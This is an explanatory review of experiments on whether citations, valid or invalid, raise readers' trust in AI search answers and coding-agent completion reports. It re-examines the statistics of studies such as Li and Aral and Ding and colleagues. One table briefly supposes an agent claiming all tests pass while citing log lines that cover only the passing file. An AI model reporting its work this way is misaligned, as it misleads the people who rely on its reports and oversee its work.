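# Do attached citations raise trust in AI answers and agent reports even when they are invalid?

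## What is cited, what is claimed and what counts as trust

AI search tools and chatbots commonly attach links to their answers, and some AI agents that carry out computer tasks attach references to recorded terminal output when they report that they have finished. Readers can use these citations to check the claims, but readers who never check also see them. Researchers have run experiments to test whether seeing a citation raises trust, even when the evidence it points to is missing or irrelevant.

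*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) includes a typical search answer to a question about the latest discoveries of the James Webb Space Telescope. According to one sentence of the answer, Webb had captured the first direct image of an exoplanet (a planet that orbits another star) and images of the Pillars of Creation, a cloud formation in the Eagle Nebula. Two numbered links follow the sentence. The first opens a NASA page about researchers using Webb to confirm an exoplanet for the first time, which is not the same as photographing one. The second opens a CNN page that covers only the part about the Pillars of Creation.

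Suppose a programmer asks a coding system to fix a bug in a payment module. The system returns a short report that ends with "all tests pass" and a marker pointing to line 212 of the terminal output. (Codex, a coding product described in OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025), attaches references of this kind.) The programmer can open line 212 to check the claim, or merge the change without checking.

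A *citation* points from a claim to a place where a reader can inspect the evidence, such as a web page in the telescope answer or a line of output in the programmer's report. An *agent* is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools such as a terminal or a browser. Its *log* records the commands it issued and the outputs its tools returned. A *completion claim* is an agent's statement that it has done a task or one of its required steps, such as "All tests pass." The marker after that statement is a *log citation* because it points into the log.

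### Four tests of a citation

A citation can go wrong in several ways, and they fall into a rough order. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, score citations on whether the link works, whether the page is on the topic of the claim, and whether the page supports the facts in the claim, and they describe the three as increasingly hard to verify. Liu and colleagues' distinction between full and partial support adds one more. The tests, then, are these:

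- *Existence*: the target is there. The link opens; the log has a line 212.
- *Topic*: the target concerns the same matter as the claim. Line 212 comes from a test run and not from the installation of a library.
- *Support*: the target backs at least part of the claim. The test run on line 212 ended in passes.
- *Whole claim*: the target backs all of it. The run covered every test, and not just the twelve in one file.

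The NASA link leads to a real page on the right topic, but the page doesn't support the claim. The CNN page supports only part of the claim it is cited for. In this report, a *valid* citation is one whose target exists and supports the claim it is attached to. Some studies use a weaker standard, and it matters which one they use.

Citations that each give a claim only partial support can fully support it together. Liu and colleagues give the example of a sentence on the health benefits of cycling, with one source for better cardiovascular health and another for lower cholesterol. The scoring counts both as good citations because together they cover the whole sentence. The two telescope links don't fully support their claim even together, because neither covers the image of the exoplanet.

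A working link to a relevant page is poor evidence that the page supports the claim. Onweller and colleagues had 14 language models write cited research reports. For the eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% of the cited pages were on topic, but the pages supported the facts in only 39 to 77% of cases, depending on the model. With GPT-5.4, every link opened and 94% of the pages were relevant, but only 48% passed the fact check. When that model was allowed up to 150 tool calls instead of 2, its fact-check score fell from 79% to 17%, while its scores for links and relevance stayed above 92%. A language model judged the citations and was calibrated against a human review of 50 to 100 of its verdicts. It marked uncertain cases as failures, so the true support rates may be somewhat higher, but the gap between the fact-check scores and the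 other two is too wide for this to explain most of it.

A link may be dead because someone took the page down or because the page never existed. Onweller and colleagues' link test also counts paywalls and timeouts as failures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) measures invented addresses separately and finds that they make up 3 to 13% of cited links.

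### What experimenters have called invalid

Experiments on trust and bad citations differ in the kind of bad citation they use. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) took nine answers from Google's AI search and replaced one reference with a bad one in seven of them. The replacement was a broken link in five answers and a working link to an irrelevant page in the other two. The other references were unchanged, so readers in the "invalid" condition saw one bad link among sound ones.

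They left two answers out of this comparison because the originals were already faulty. One, on how often adults need vaccines, recommended a booster for ages 19 to 26 but cited an article that recommends it for a much wider age range. The article didn't support the answer's recommendation, a problem that Onweller and colleagues found to be common and that the comparison of valid with invalid links did not cover.

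In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) let participants ask ChatGPT their own questions and attached either "valid" or "random" links to the answers. The random links were real pages collected for other participants' questions, so they were generally off topic. The valid links were the top Google results for the text of the answer. Nobody checked that those pages supported the answer, so "probably on topic" would be a more accurate label than "valid".

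Two other studies examine citations that were already in the answers instead of planting them. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to classify the citations in about 800 conversations as supporting, irrelevant or contradicting. A contradicting page is on topic but does not support the claim. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) examines a cruder fault, in-text citations that do not match the reference list. Human judges were less likely to choose answers with these mismatches.

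That last result makes sense because some faults take more effort to notice than others. A mismatch with the reference list is visible on the page. A link to an unrelated site may be recognizable from its address, which Ding and colleagues' participants could see by moving the mouse over the number. Discovering a broken link takes a click. To notice that a relevant page doesn't support the claim, a reader has to open and read it, and recognizing partial support also requires checking the page against the claim's exact wording. So an experiment with broken links does not show how readers treat a relevant page that fails to support the claim, and there is no particular reason to expect the same result for both.

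### Trust, reliance and scrutiny

*Trust* here means a reader's stated belief that a claim or system is credible. *Trust Me on This* (2026) defines it in nearly the same way, as belief in the credibility and factual correctness of the information, and separates it from usefulness, since a reader may find a summary useful for a quick overview but not want to base an important decision on it. Researchers usually measure trust with ratings. Ding and colleagues used a single slider from 1 to 10. Li and Aral averaged five seven-point ratings of whether the answer was accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy. The two measures differ slightly, because an answer with links could score higher on "complete" without anyone thinking it more accurate.

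Miroyan and colleagues didn't ask participants to rate trust, but showed them two answers side by side and had them vote for the one they preferred. A person may prefer the answer with more links because links are useful to have, without trusting it more.

*Reliance* is the behaviour of acting on a claim or accepting it as one's own answer, and it is called *overreliance* when the claim is wrong. Reliance may not match people's trust ratings. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that matches the claims in an AI answer about scholarly papers to the evidence for them. Participants reported trust in the language model that was 0.44 standard deviations lower with this interface than with a baseline, but their reliance did not change significantly. The study was small, so this result does not prove that reliance stayed the same, but the ratings alone would have led readers to expect a drop.

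*Scrutiny* is the checking a reader does before accepting a claim, such as opening the source, reading the log or rerunning the tests. A reader can rate an answer nine out of ten and still open the source, out of curiosity or because the decision is important. Ding and colleagues nonetheless come close to treating scrutiny as the opposite of trust, drawing on the philosopher Annette Baier for the idea that to trust someone is to stop monitoring them. Li and Aral's results suggest that trust and scrutiny can rise together. On average, participants who saw references gave higher trust ratings than those who saw the same answers without them, and they also spent about six seconds longer on each answer and clicked slightly more. The click count covers the whole page, including the rating buttons, so it is only a rough measure of how often participants opened sources.

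In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 people use the Copilot assistant in Microsoft's Edge browser. They found that citations made answers seem more trustworthy without participants feeling a need to check them. Interface design may contribute. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), a study of 1,517 references in nine chatbots, concludes that current designs often reduce references to "static decorations".

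### The presence effect and the validity effect

Suppose an experimenter shows the same answers to three randomly assigned groups, with no citations for the first, invalid citations for the second and valid citations for the third. Two differences between the group means matter.

Presence effect = mean trust with an invalid citation − mean trust with no citation

Validity effect = mean trust with a valid citation − mean trust with an invalid citation

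As an invented example, suppose readers' mean trust ratings on a 10-point scale are 6.0 with no citation, 6.8 with an invalid citation and 7.1 with a valid one. The presence effect is 6.8 − 6.0 = 0.8 points, and the validity effect is 7.1 − 6.8 = 0.3 points. A valid citation would raise trust by 1.1 points in total, and an invalid one would produce nearly three quarters of that gain.

A study that only compares "citations" with "no citations" cannot separate the presence effect from the validity effect. If half of its cited answers had valid links and half had invalid ones, it would find a rise of 0.95 in this example, which matches neither effect. Mixing valid links into the invalid condition causes a similar problem. With one bad link among several good ones, for example, the study measures only the drop in trust from that one link, which could be close to zero even if readers would react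 strongly to an answer whose links were all bad. Averages also don't show which readers changed their ratings. A presence effect of 0.8 could come from every reader's rating rising by 0.8, or from a fifth of readers going up by four points while the rest ignored the links.

The claim that invalid citations raise trust has a weak and a strong version. The *weak thesis* is that the presence effect is above zero, meaning readers trust an answer with an invalid citation more than one with no citation. The *strong thesis* also says that the validity effect is zero, meaning readers trust an answer as much with an invalid citation as with a valid one. The invented numbers fit the weak thesis but contradict the strong one.

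The strong thesis is much harder to establish, because it requires showing that there is no difference. An estimate of 0.3 for the validity effect, with a margin of error of 0.4 either way, is consistent with no difference but does not rule one out. The margin has to be narrow enough to exclude any difference that matters. The strong thesis might well hold for some faults and not others, such as for broken links that nobody clicks but not for links with plainly absurd addresses.

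### True claims and false ones

A citation is valid if its source supports the claim, so a false claim can have a valid citation and a true claim can have an invalid one.

| | Citation valid | Citation invalid |
|---|---|---|
| **Claim true** | The answer is right and the linked page backs it. All tests pass, and the cited lines show the full run. | The answer is right but the link is dead or irrelevant. All tests pass, but the cited line is from the installation. |
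| **Claim false** | The linked page contains an error and the answer repeats it. A faulty test tool printed a pass, and the agent cited it. | The answer is wrong and the linked page does not back it. Two tests failed, and the cited lines cover only the file that passed. |

Extra trust does harm only in the bottom row. When the claim is true and the link is dead, a reader who trusts the answer more because of the link does so for a bad reason but ends up closer to the truth. The reader may well pick up a bad habit this way, but the habit does harm later, when the reader meets a false claim.

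This limits what the existing designs can measure. They can show that a bad link raises trust in an answer, but not how often readers accept a false answer because a bad link came with it. Li and Aral changed the links but not the text of the answers, and they dropped the two answers they knew to be inaccurate from the comparison of valid with invalid links. Five of the seven remaining answers deal with contested policy questions such as gun control, where "true" is an awkward label. Ding and colleagues did not sort ChatGPT's answers by whether they were right.

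The effect of a link on trust in true claims doesn't reliably predict its effect on false ones. A link may add little if readers know the claim is false, or it may add more if they are unsure and rely on it more than they would for a claim they already believed. A higher trust rating also may not change a decision. A programmer who merges code only when their confidence reaches 7 out of 10 won't merge it at either 6.0 or 6.8.

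To measure the harm, an experimenter would have to show people false claims with and without citations and count how many they accept in each case. Suppose, using invented figures, that 50 of an agent's 1,000 completion claims are false. If programmers accept 40% of the false claims without citations and 60% with invalid log citations, the citations raise the number of false claims accepted from 20 to 30. The experimenter couldn't work out either number from trust ratings of the 950 true claims.

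## Experiments that attached invalid citations to AI answers

Two randomised experiments, one by Ding and colleagues and one by Li and Aral, come close to comparing no citation, an invalid citation and a valid one. Both found that people trust AI answers more when they include citations, and both teams state in their abstracts that this holds even for invalid citations. The first finding is reasonably solid, though the effect is small. The claim about invalid citations is less well supported than the abstracts suggest.

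### How the two experiments worked

In March 2024, Ding and colleagues recruited 303 people through Prolific, a website for paid research studies. Each participant typed in ten questions they chose themselves, read ChatGPT's answers (cut to three sentences if they ran longer) and rated their trust in each one. The researchers randomly assigned 108 participants to see no citations, 96 to see one citation per answer and 101 to see five. These group sizes add up to 305, so at least one of them is slightly off. Among the 197 people who saw citations, 110 got "valid" links and 87 got random ones.

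The software searched for the links classed as valid only after ChatGPT had written the answer, so they weren't the answer's sources, and some were probably invalid. The search also made cited answers appear slightly later than uncited ones. Participants could have taken this delay as a sign that the system was looking something up, which might have raised trust a little regardless of the links. The delay can't explain a difference in trust between valid and random links, because the software ran the search for both.

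Li and Aral registered their analysis plan in advance and randomly assigned 4,927 US adults to six groups. Two groups are relevant here. Both read the same nine AI answers, 814 people without references and 785 with them. For seven of the nine answers, the researchers also prepared a version with the same text but one bad link. Each person in the reference group saw the bad version of three of those seven answers, chosen at random, and the original version of the other four. The researchers could then compare each person's ratings of answers with and without a bad link, which removes the effect of differences in how trusting people are.

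### Any citation against no citation

Ding and colleagues' participants rated answers without citations 7.73 out of 10 on average, answers with one citation 8.10, and answers with five citations 8.17. Overall, cited answers scored about 0.41 points higher than uncited ones, roughly a sixth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual ratings spread). The difference between factual and other questions was about as large, with answers to factual questions scoring 0.37 points higher.

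The 0.07-point gap between one and five citations was far from significant. Links after the first don't seem to raise trust much, although a gain of a quarter of a point is still consistent with the data. Both groups also had a mix of valid and random links.

In Li and Aral's experiment, references raised trust by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale, less than a tenth of a standard deviation. They raised willingness to share the answer with a friend by 0.12 points. Colour-coding an answer's statements by certainty lowered trust by 0.16 points.

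Both sets of results look more precise than they are. Someone who generally trusts AI will tend to rate all ten answers highly, so ten ratings from one person provide less information than ten ratings from ten people. The regression command in Ding and colleagues' supplement does not adjust for this. Their comparison of zero, one and five citations has 3,037 degrees of freedom (3,040 ratings minus three groups), which would be correct only if each rating came from a different person.

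Li and Aral's main regression has the same weakness, but they also ran a check that avoids it. They shuffled the group assignments 500 times, and 3% of the shuffles produced an effect as large as the real one by chance alone, while the regression gave a probability below 0.1%. A probability of 3% implies a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) of about 0.042, twice the 0.020 in their regression table. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of references is then about 0.01 to 0.17, instead of 0.05 to 0.13.

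If each person's ratings are as similar to one another in Ding and colleagues' data as in the other experiment, their standard errors should roughly double too. The interval around their estimated increase of 0.41 points would then run from about 0.03 to 0.78. Citations probably raised trust in both experiments, but both intervals only narrowly exclude zero.

Li and Aral also looked at the nine topics separately. References raised trust significantly on three of them: jobs replaced by AI, civilian oversight of police, and government policy to fight inflation. There was no significant rise for gun control, immigration, taxes, healthcare, vaccines or climate change. This split is weak evidence that references work on some topics and not on others, because each topic has only about 800 ratings per group. Even if references raised trust by exactly 0.09 points on every topic, each topic would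 have about a one in three chance of reaching significance, so we would expect about three of the nine to reach it. In a separate test, Li and Aral did find some evidence that the effect on trust varies between topics (adjusted p = 0.03), but they found no such evidence for willingness to share.

References raised trust more among participants without a college degree and among those who worked outside technology. How often participants used generative AI made no significant difference to this effect.

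### Invalid citations against no citation

The weak thesis depends on comparing people who saw invalid citations with people who saw none. Neither paper reports a test of this difference for the whole sample, but it can be estimated for both by subtraction.

Ding and colleagues' regression has one term for having a citation and another for the citation being random:

trust = baseline + 0.394 × (has a citation) − 0.268 × (citation is random) + demographic terms

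If the equation counts only people who saw citations as "random", a valid citation adds 0.394 points and a random one adds 0.394 − 0.268 = 0.126 points. The supplement gives no standard error for the 0.126. Based on the group sizes and the spread of the ratings, the standard error is about 0.11 if every rating is independent, and about 0.22 after the doubling described above. With the larger error, the 95% interval is roughly −0.3 to 0.6, which includes both zero and the 0.394 estimated for a valid citation.

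*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), the conference version, reports in its abstract that the significant increase in trust held "even when the citations were random", but none of its published analyses establishes this. On the reading above, the significant coefficient of 0.394 compares valid citations with none. The comparison of zero, one and five citations combines valid and random links. The only direct test of random citations against none covers only answers whose citations a participant had checked by moving the mouse over them. Those answers averaged 7.55, slightly below the 7.73 for uncited answers, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.38). People who check a citation may well have doubted the answer already, so this test is a poor guide to how random citations affect people who don't check.

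About 44% of the people who saw citations got random ones, so the equation predicts that cited answers score 0.394 − 0.44 × 0.268, or about 0.28 points, above uncited ones, but the actual averages differ by 0.41. The demographic terms are unlikely to explain the gap, because random assignment should have made the groups similar. Some people in the no-citation group may also have been labelled "random" in the data, since the researchers describe the design as three numbers of citations crossed with two kinds. In that case the subtraction is wrong, and the true difference between random citations and none is probably closer to 0.2 points. Ding and colleagues' data and code are online, so anyone could check this by comparing the averages of those two groups.

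In Li and Aral's experiment, references raised trust by 0.09 points on average, and answers with a bad link scored 0.02 points below answers with their original links. Subtracting the second figure from the first leaves a gain of about 0.08 points for answers with a bad link. The sampling error is at least as large as for the overall effect, so the uncertainty interval extends down to about zero. A bigger problem is that these answers still had their other links, and the good links may account for most of the gain.

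Both estimates point toward the weak thesis. It would be somewhat surprising if the true effect were zero, given how few people check the linked sources. But the researchers have shown the effect less directly than they suggest in their abstracts.

### Valid citations against invalid ones

The two experiments seem to disagree on the strong thesis. Ding and colleagues found that random citations scored 0.27 points lower than valid ones, which they calculated to be a significant difference. Apparently, enough participants noticed something to lower the average. If the standard errors are doubled, the interval runs from a drop of about 0.63 points to a rise of 0.09, so the difference could be due to chance. But if any of the "valid" links led to pages that didn't support the answers, the measured difference would be too small. Any mislabelled participants in the no-citation group would shrink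 it further.

Li and Aral found a drop of only 0.021 points (standard error 0.014) and concluded that whether the references are valid does not affect trust. But with the printed standard error, the data are compatible with anything from a drop of 0.05 points to a rise of 0.01. Their shuffling test again gave a weaker result than the regression (p = 0.41), and it implies a wider interval, from a drop of about 0.07 points to a rise of 0.03.

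A drop of 0.07 points is tiny on a seven-point scale, but it is large relative to the benefit of having references, which raised trust by only about 0.09 points. A single bad link could wipe out most of that benefit or none of it. The experiment doesn't show which, so it doesn't establish the strong thesis.

One of their checks makes a large reaction to a bad link look unlikely. In three groups that saw no references, the software still assigned people to a "baseline" and a "variation" version of each answer, although the two were identical. The differences between them were −0.012, −0.012 and −0.028 points. The effect of a bad link, −0.021, is within that range.

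The estimate for broken links is also much more precise than the one for irrelevant links. The five answers with a broken link showed a drop of 0.021 points (standard error 0.017). Only two answers had an irrelevant link, and they showed a drop of 0.009 points (standard error 0.066), so the data are compatible with a drop for irrelevant links that is larger than the entire benefit of references.

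Li and Aral also tested whether an early bad link makes people more wary. Participants spent the most time on the first answer they saw, so they had the best chance of noticing a bad link there. However, a bad link in that answer did not significantly lower their trust in it or in the nine answers as a whole.

The two experiments may not conflict as much as their conclusions suggest. Ding and colleagues' random group saw only random links for ten answers in a row, on questions they had chosen themselves, and could read an off-topic address without clicking. Li and Aral's participants saw one bad link in a list of sound ones, and usually had to click on it to find out it was bad. It makes sense that frequent, easily noticed faults would lower trust more. Neither experiment deliberately tested a working link to a relevant page that doesn't support the claim.

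### Votes for answers with unsupported citations

Miroyan and colleagues have some evidence on that fault. They collected 12,652 votes between March and May 2025, each on a pair of answers from two anonymous AI search systems, and analysed them with a Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for turning the results of pairwise contests into scores. With a term added for a feature of the answers, the chance that answer A beats answer B is

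P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s + βd))

where s is the difference in strength between the two systems, d is the difference in the feature, such as the number of citations, on a normalised scale, and β measures how strongly that feature goes with winning. If β is zero, the feature makes no difference.

The coefficient (β) for the number of citations was 0.209, which means that between two equally strong systems, an answer ahead by one unit on the normalised citation scale would win about 55% of the time. The coefficient for answer length was larger, at 0.334.

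For the roughly 800 conversations in which a language model had judged the citations, the researchers counted supporting, irrelevant and contradicting citations separately. Voters favoured answers with more supporting citations (β = 0.29) and answers with more irrelevant ones (β = 0.27) by almost the same amount. In the examples of "irrelevant" citations they examined, the researchers found loosely related sources and claims that differed subtly from the content of the page. These are harder to spot than a random link, which may be why voters didn't penalise them.

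Miroyan and colleagues describe the analysis as purely correlational, so it can't show that the citations caused the preference. An answer that makes more claims will tend to have more citations of every kind, including irrelevant ones, and people may like it because it covers more. The figures of 0.29 and 0.27 would then be nearly equal because both reflect the number of claims. Contradicting citations had no significant association with the votes, perhaps because voters noticed some of them or because there were too few to measure.

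At least some voters seem to have cared about which sources an answer cited, as well as how many. Among answers with the same number of citations, those that cited technology sites, community blogs or social media did slightly better, and those that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse. The researchers suspect that Wikipedia articles are often too broad for the question or unsuited to questions about recent events.

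### Adopting an answer, and questions where sources matter

*Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, a 2025 pilot study by Sohn, Hong and Park, asked six adults to decide whether to adopt an AI's answers to obscure trivia questions as their own, which commits a reader more than stating a preference or giving a rating. Half of the answers were wrong, and each had a button that opened either a matching source or a working but clearly unrelated page. Some answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure", to test whether this would prompt people to check.

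When participants opened the source, they adopted 58% of the answers with a matching source and 16% of those with an unrelated one. Across all 240 trials, whether or not participants opened the source, the rates were much closer, at 60% and 55%. This fits the idea that a bad citation makes people less likely to adopt an answer only if they look at the source.

The figures don't fit together very well. Participants adopted about 66 of the 120 answers with unrelated sources. They opened the sources for 64 of these answers and adopted about 10 of those 64, so they adopted essentially all of the 56 answers whose sources they didn't open. By the same calculation, when the sources matched, they adopted only about 40 of the 64 answers whose sources they didn't open. The two rates should be similar, because participants couldn't know whether a source matched without opening it. The percentages may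 be averages over participants who checked at very different rates, or the tables may contain an error. With only six participants, the results would be weak evidence anyway. Sohn and colleagues' design is more useful than their results because it measures reliance and includes wrong answers.

In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog gave readers only truthful information about sources, so the study did not test invalid citations. They showed 21 crowd workers pairs of answers, one better than the other, and asked which they trusted more, first without and then with extra information. In the part on sources, the better answer came with a list of supporting passages and the worse one with a notice that it had no traceable origin. Workers switched from the worse answer to the better one in 23 of 100 comparisons. The notice may have contributed as much to these switches as the passages did.

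In their comments, the workers often treated sources as decisive for factual questions and dismissed them for subjective ones. This pattern is plausible, but six people supplied three fifths of the judgements, and the researchers did not set out to compare the two kinds of question. If it holds more widely, Li and Aral's policy questions may understate how much a citation adds to trust in a plain statement of fact, such as "All tests pass".

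### The two theses, and true and false claims

| Study | Weak thesis: invalid citations raise trust above no citation | Strong thesis: invalid citations do as well as valid ones | Claims tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Leans towards it: about 0.1 to 0.2 points out of 10, with no direct test on all answers | Leans against it: random links scored 0.27 points lower | True and false claims mixed, with valid and invalid citations |
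| Li and Aral | Leans towards it: about 0.08 points out of 7, with one bad link among good ones | Compatible with it, but can't establish it | Mostly contested policy claims, with valid and invalid citations; two answers with known errors |
| Miroyan and colleagues | Compatible with it, but measures votes and not trust | Compatible with it, but only as a correlation | True and false claims mixed, with valid and invalid citations |
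| Sohn and colleagues | No test, because every answer had a citation | Against it when readers opened the source; unclear otherwise | Equal numbers of true and false claims, but no separate results |
| Łajewska and Balog | No test | No test | Valid citations only |

Almost no experiment has tested false claims with invalid citations, the case where citations can do harm. The closest test is a by-product of Li and Aral's experiment. Google's answer about government policy to fight inflation recommended raising public spending and cutting taxes, which are measures against *deflation*. One of its references was an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Li and Aral left this answer out of their comparison of valid with invalid links, but kept it in the comparison of references with no references. Inflation policy was one of the three topics on which references significantly raised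 trust, and they also raised willingness to share the answer.

People rated a partly wrong answer as more trustworthy with references, even though the title of one reference pointed to the mistake. This result comes from a single answer, and some of its other content and references may have been sound. Trust ratings for the vaccine answer, which also had a known error, did not rise significantly.

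## Whether citations make readers check less

Participants could have caught the mistake in Google's inflation answer by checking its references. How much harm bad citations do depends on how often readers check them and whether seeing a citation makes readers less likely to check. Researchers have measured how often people check citations, and whether people who trust an answer more check it less. Neither measurement shows whether adding a citation reduces checking, because a reader who ignores a link might have accepted the same answer without one.

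### How often readers check

In their experiment, Ding and colleagues counted an answer as checked if a participant moved the mouse over a citation number, which showed the source's address. Participants checked 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations (9.8%), and 83 of the 197 people who saw citations (42%) checked at least once in ten answers. Some of these mouse movements were probably accidental, and participants could see an address without reading the page, so they probably read a source for well under 10% of the answers. However, the count leaves out anyone who looked up the answer in another browser tab.

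People who saw five citations per answer were more likely to check at least once (59 of 101) than people who saw one (24 of 96). But they also had five times as many citation numbers to move the mouse over, so this doesn't mean they were more careful. If each number independently had the same one-in-four chance of being checked, 76% of the five-citation group (1 − 0.75⁵) would have checked at least once, compared with the actual 58%. Participants checked about as often at the end of the ten questions as at the beginning.

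Surveys give higher figures. The Association of Online Publishers, a UK trade body, commissioned the polling company Ipsos to ask about 1,000 people in the UK what they do with AI answers. *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one media link in a response. The figure was 34% for a Google search with an AI summary at the top and 37% for AI Mode, Google's chat-style search. Press Gazette's *Google may buy publishers time* reports 41% for a Google search without a summary.

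The 26% is the share of people who said they would click, and it covers only links to news and media sites. It also includes people who would click for reasons other than checking. For example, ChatGPT users were most likely to want to go further when the subject was an image gallery. The association's members depend on visits to their sites, so it has an interest in publicising low click rates, although the survey's figures are not especially low compared with other studies.

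The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that 4% of respondents across 27 countries and territories said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source, compared with 19% for search engines. Only 9% of respondents used chatbots for news at all, so the 4% is roughly four in ten of those who could have clicked. The institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that, in six countries, a third of people said they consistently click the source links in AI search answers, while 28% said they rarely or never do.

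These self-reports are hard to reconcile with a rate of 10% for just hovering over a citation number. The Reuters Institute warns that people may misremember their behavior or give the answer that sounds responsible. The questions also differ, since someone who clicks a citation in one answer out of five might honestly call that "often".

Checking is only one reason people click on sources. Among chatbot users who click through to news sources, 51% told the Reuters Institute they wanted more detail, compared with 59% of search users and 60% of social media users. Chatbot users were more likely than the others to say they wanted to verify the news or find out about its source. About a third of people who use chatbots for news also said they ask the chatbot itself how reliable a source is. Click counts leave out this kind of checking, though it is perhaps not a very good kind.

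Click rates are low for Google searches too, not just for AI answers. As many as 68% of US Google searches in the first four months of 2026 ended without a click through to a public website, according to figures in UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*.

People check far more when checking is easy and is part of their task. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) asked 208 people to assess eight claims with an AI fact-checker. For each claim, participants saw the AI's verdict of true or false, its certainty as a percentage, and two boxes that opened the evidence documents on the same page. They then chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research. Most participants (64%) opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. In earlier studies the paper cites, where the evidence was behind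 links to outside websites, only 10 to 28% of people clicked.

The difference is probably so large because participants didn't have to leave the page, the researchers had told them that their job was to judge the AI's verdict, and they had up to five minutes per claim. None of this applies to someone who asks a chatbot a casual question. The 64% rate is therefore a poor guide to everyday behaviour, but it shows that people can and will look at evidence under the right conditions.

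### Whether people who trust more check less

In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, people who trusted an answer less checked its citations more. Each extra point of trust on the 10-point scale went with 0.058 fewer checks per answer. The researchers describe the checking variable as yes-or-no, but their regression implies that it averaged at least 0.3 for cited answers, about three times the share of those answers that participants checked at all. The variable probably counts every time a participant moved the mouse over a citation number. If so, a one-point drop in trust went with an increase in checks equal to at most about a fifth of the average. The association would still be significant if the standard error were doubled.

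Their abstract reports "a significant decrease in trust when participants checked the citations", which suggests that checking lowered trust, but the same pattern would appear if people were more likely to check answers they already doubted. Suppose, with invented numbers, that readers doubt 20% of answers and rate their trust in them at 5, and rate the other 80% at 8.5. They check 30% of the doubtful answers and 5% of the others. Even if checking never changes a rating, the checked answers average 6.4 and the unchecked ones almost 8.0, because most of the checked answers were already doubted.

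Ding and colleagues treat checking as a sign of distrust, so their theory predicts this kind of selection. Two of their other results suggest that checking did little to lower trust, even when the links were random. First, participants trusted answers whose random citations they had checked about as much as answers with no citations. But the data are compatible with anything from a drop of about 0.6 points to a rise of 0.2, and that range doesn't account for repeated ratings. Second, ratings didn't change significantly between the three answers before a check and the three after it, although the researchers had expected trust to fall after someone came across a random link. This comparison can't rule out a drop in trust in the checked answer itself.

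Their data would allow a better test. Participants had to move the mouse over a number to see whether the link was valid or random, so chance decided what they found the first time they checked. If ratings were lower after a first check that revealed a random link than after one that revealed a valid link, what participants found must have changed their trust. Later checks are less useful because someone who has already seen one random link may expect another.

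According to the supplement, participants made about 0.21 fewer checks per answer when the links were random than when they were valid. This is a little surprising, because irrelevant links might be expected to make people suspicious. Participants couldn't tell that the links were random until they had looked at one, so perhaps seeing an irrelevant address put them off checking the rest. The difference could also have come from a few people who moved the mouse over valid links repeatedly.

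Warren and colleagues found a similar association in their fact-checking study. After each claim, participants reported which information they had based their decision on, and they chose the evidence documents 68% of the time. People who trusted the AI more reported using the evidence less (r = −0.29) and relied more on the AI's written explanations (r = 0.26). Differences in trust account for about 8% of the variation in reported use of the evidence.

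Trust and checking could easily have influenced each other here. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". But the researchers measured trust only after all eight claims, and they had chosen the claims so that the AI was wrong about half of them. Participants who read the evidence closely had more chances to discover these errors, which would lower their trust. Another participant said the AI seemed less trustworthy when its decision contradicted the evidence.

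Li and Aral have data on far more people, but the associations they found are tiny. Each extra point of trust on their seven-point scale was associated with 1.1 fewer seconds on the page, out of more than 50, and 0.11 more clicks. Trust explained about 0.1% of the variation in each measure. They suggest that people who trust AI answers may evaluate them less critically. That may be true, but someone who already knows an answer is right will also rate it highly and move on quickly.

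The relationship between trusting a source and checking it may not be linear, either. In the publishers' survey, about a third of people who completely trusted a source felt no need to click through to it, and Reeves reports about the same proportion among people who completely distrusted the source. A reader who thinks a source is worthless has little reason to open it. Press Gazette also reports that more than 90% of people who completely trusted the cited source trusted the AI answer. These readers may have relied on the publisher's name instead of reading the article.

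Researchers could separate the two directions by asking a randomly chosen half of the participants to open the link and giving the other half no such instruction. Doubters would then be equally common in both groups, and any difference in average trust would come from the checking.

### Whether adding a citation causes less checking

Li and Aral's randomised comparison is the best test of whether citations affect scrutiny. People spent 5.9 more seconds and made 0.33 more clicks per answer when references were included. At face value, this is the opposite of what we would expect if citations made people check less.

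We can learn very little from the clicks, though. An answer without links has almost nothing to click, so adding links will raise the total even if participants are only slightly curious about the references. Most of the roughly eight clicks per page were on the rating buttons. If every extra click had opened a link, participants would have opened about one link for every three answers.

The increase of 0.33 clicks is uncertain. If its standard error needs doubling, as the one for trust did, the 95% interval runs from slightly below zero to about 0.7 clicks. Three other groups saw AI answers with a general explanation of AI search, colour-coded certainty or feedback from other users instead of reference links. They made 0.41 to 0.44 fewer clicks per page than the group that saw plain answers, which also had no references to open. Since click totals can differ that much between groups without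 references, the 0.33 difference may have little to do with people opening references.

The extra time is more convincing, because it would remain significant even if the standard error were doubled. Most of it came in the first three answers. Participants may have spent it opening sources, or just reading the list of references, which made the page longer. Nothing suggests that it helped them find bad links, since they spent 1.2 seconds longer on answers with an invalid link than on answers without one, with a standard error of 2.5 seconds.

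An invented example shows how clicks can rise while checking falls. Suppose 1,000 people read a wrong answer without links, and 150 of them look the matter up in a search engine. Another 1,000 people read the same answer with links. Of these, 120 open a link and 60 do their own search, including 40 who do both. Link clicks rise from 0 to 120, but the number of people who check in any way falls from 150 to 140. Suppose a search exposes the mistake 60% of the time, while opening a link without searching exposes it 20% of the time, because the cited page is on topic but doesn't cover the disputed point. Then 90 people in the first group find the mistake, compared with 52 in the second.

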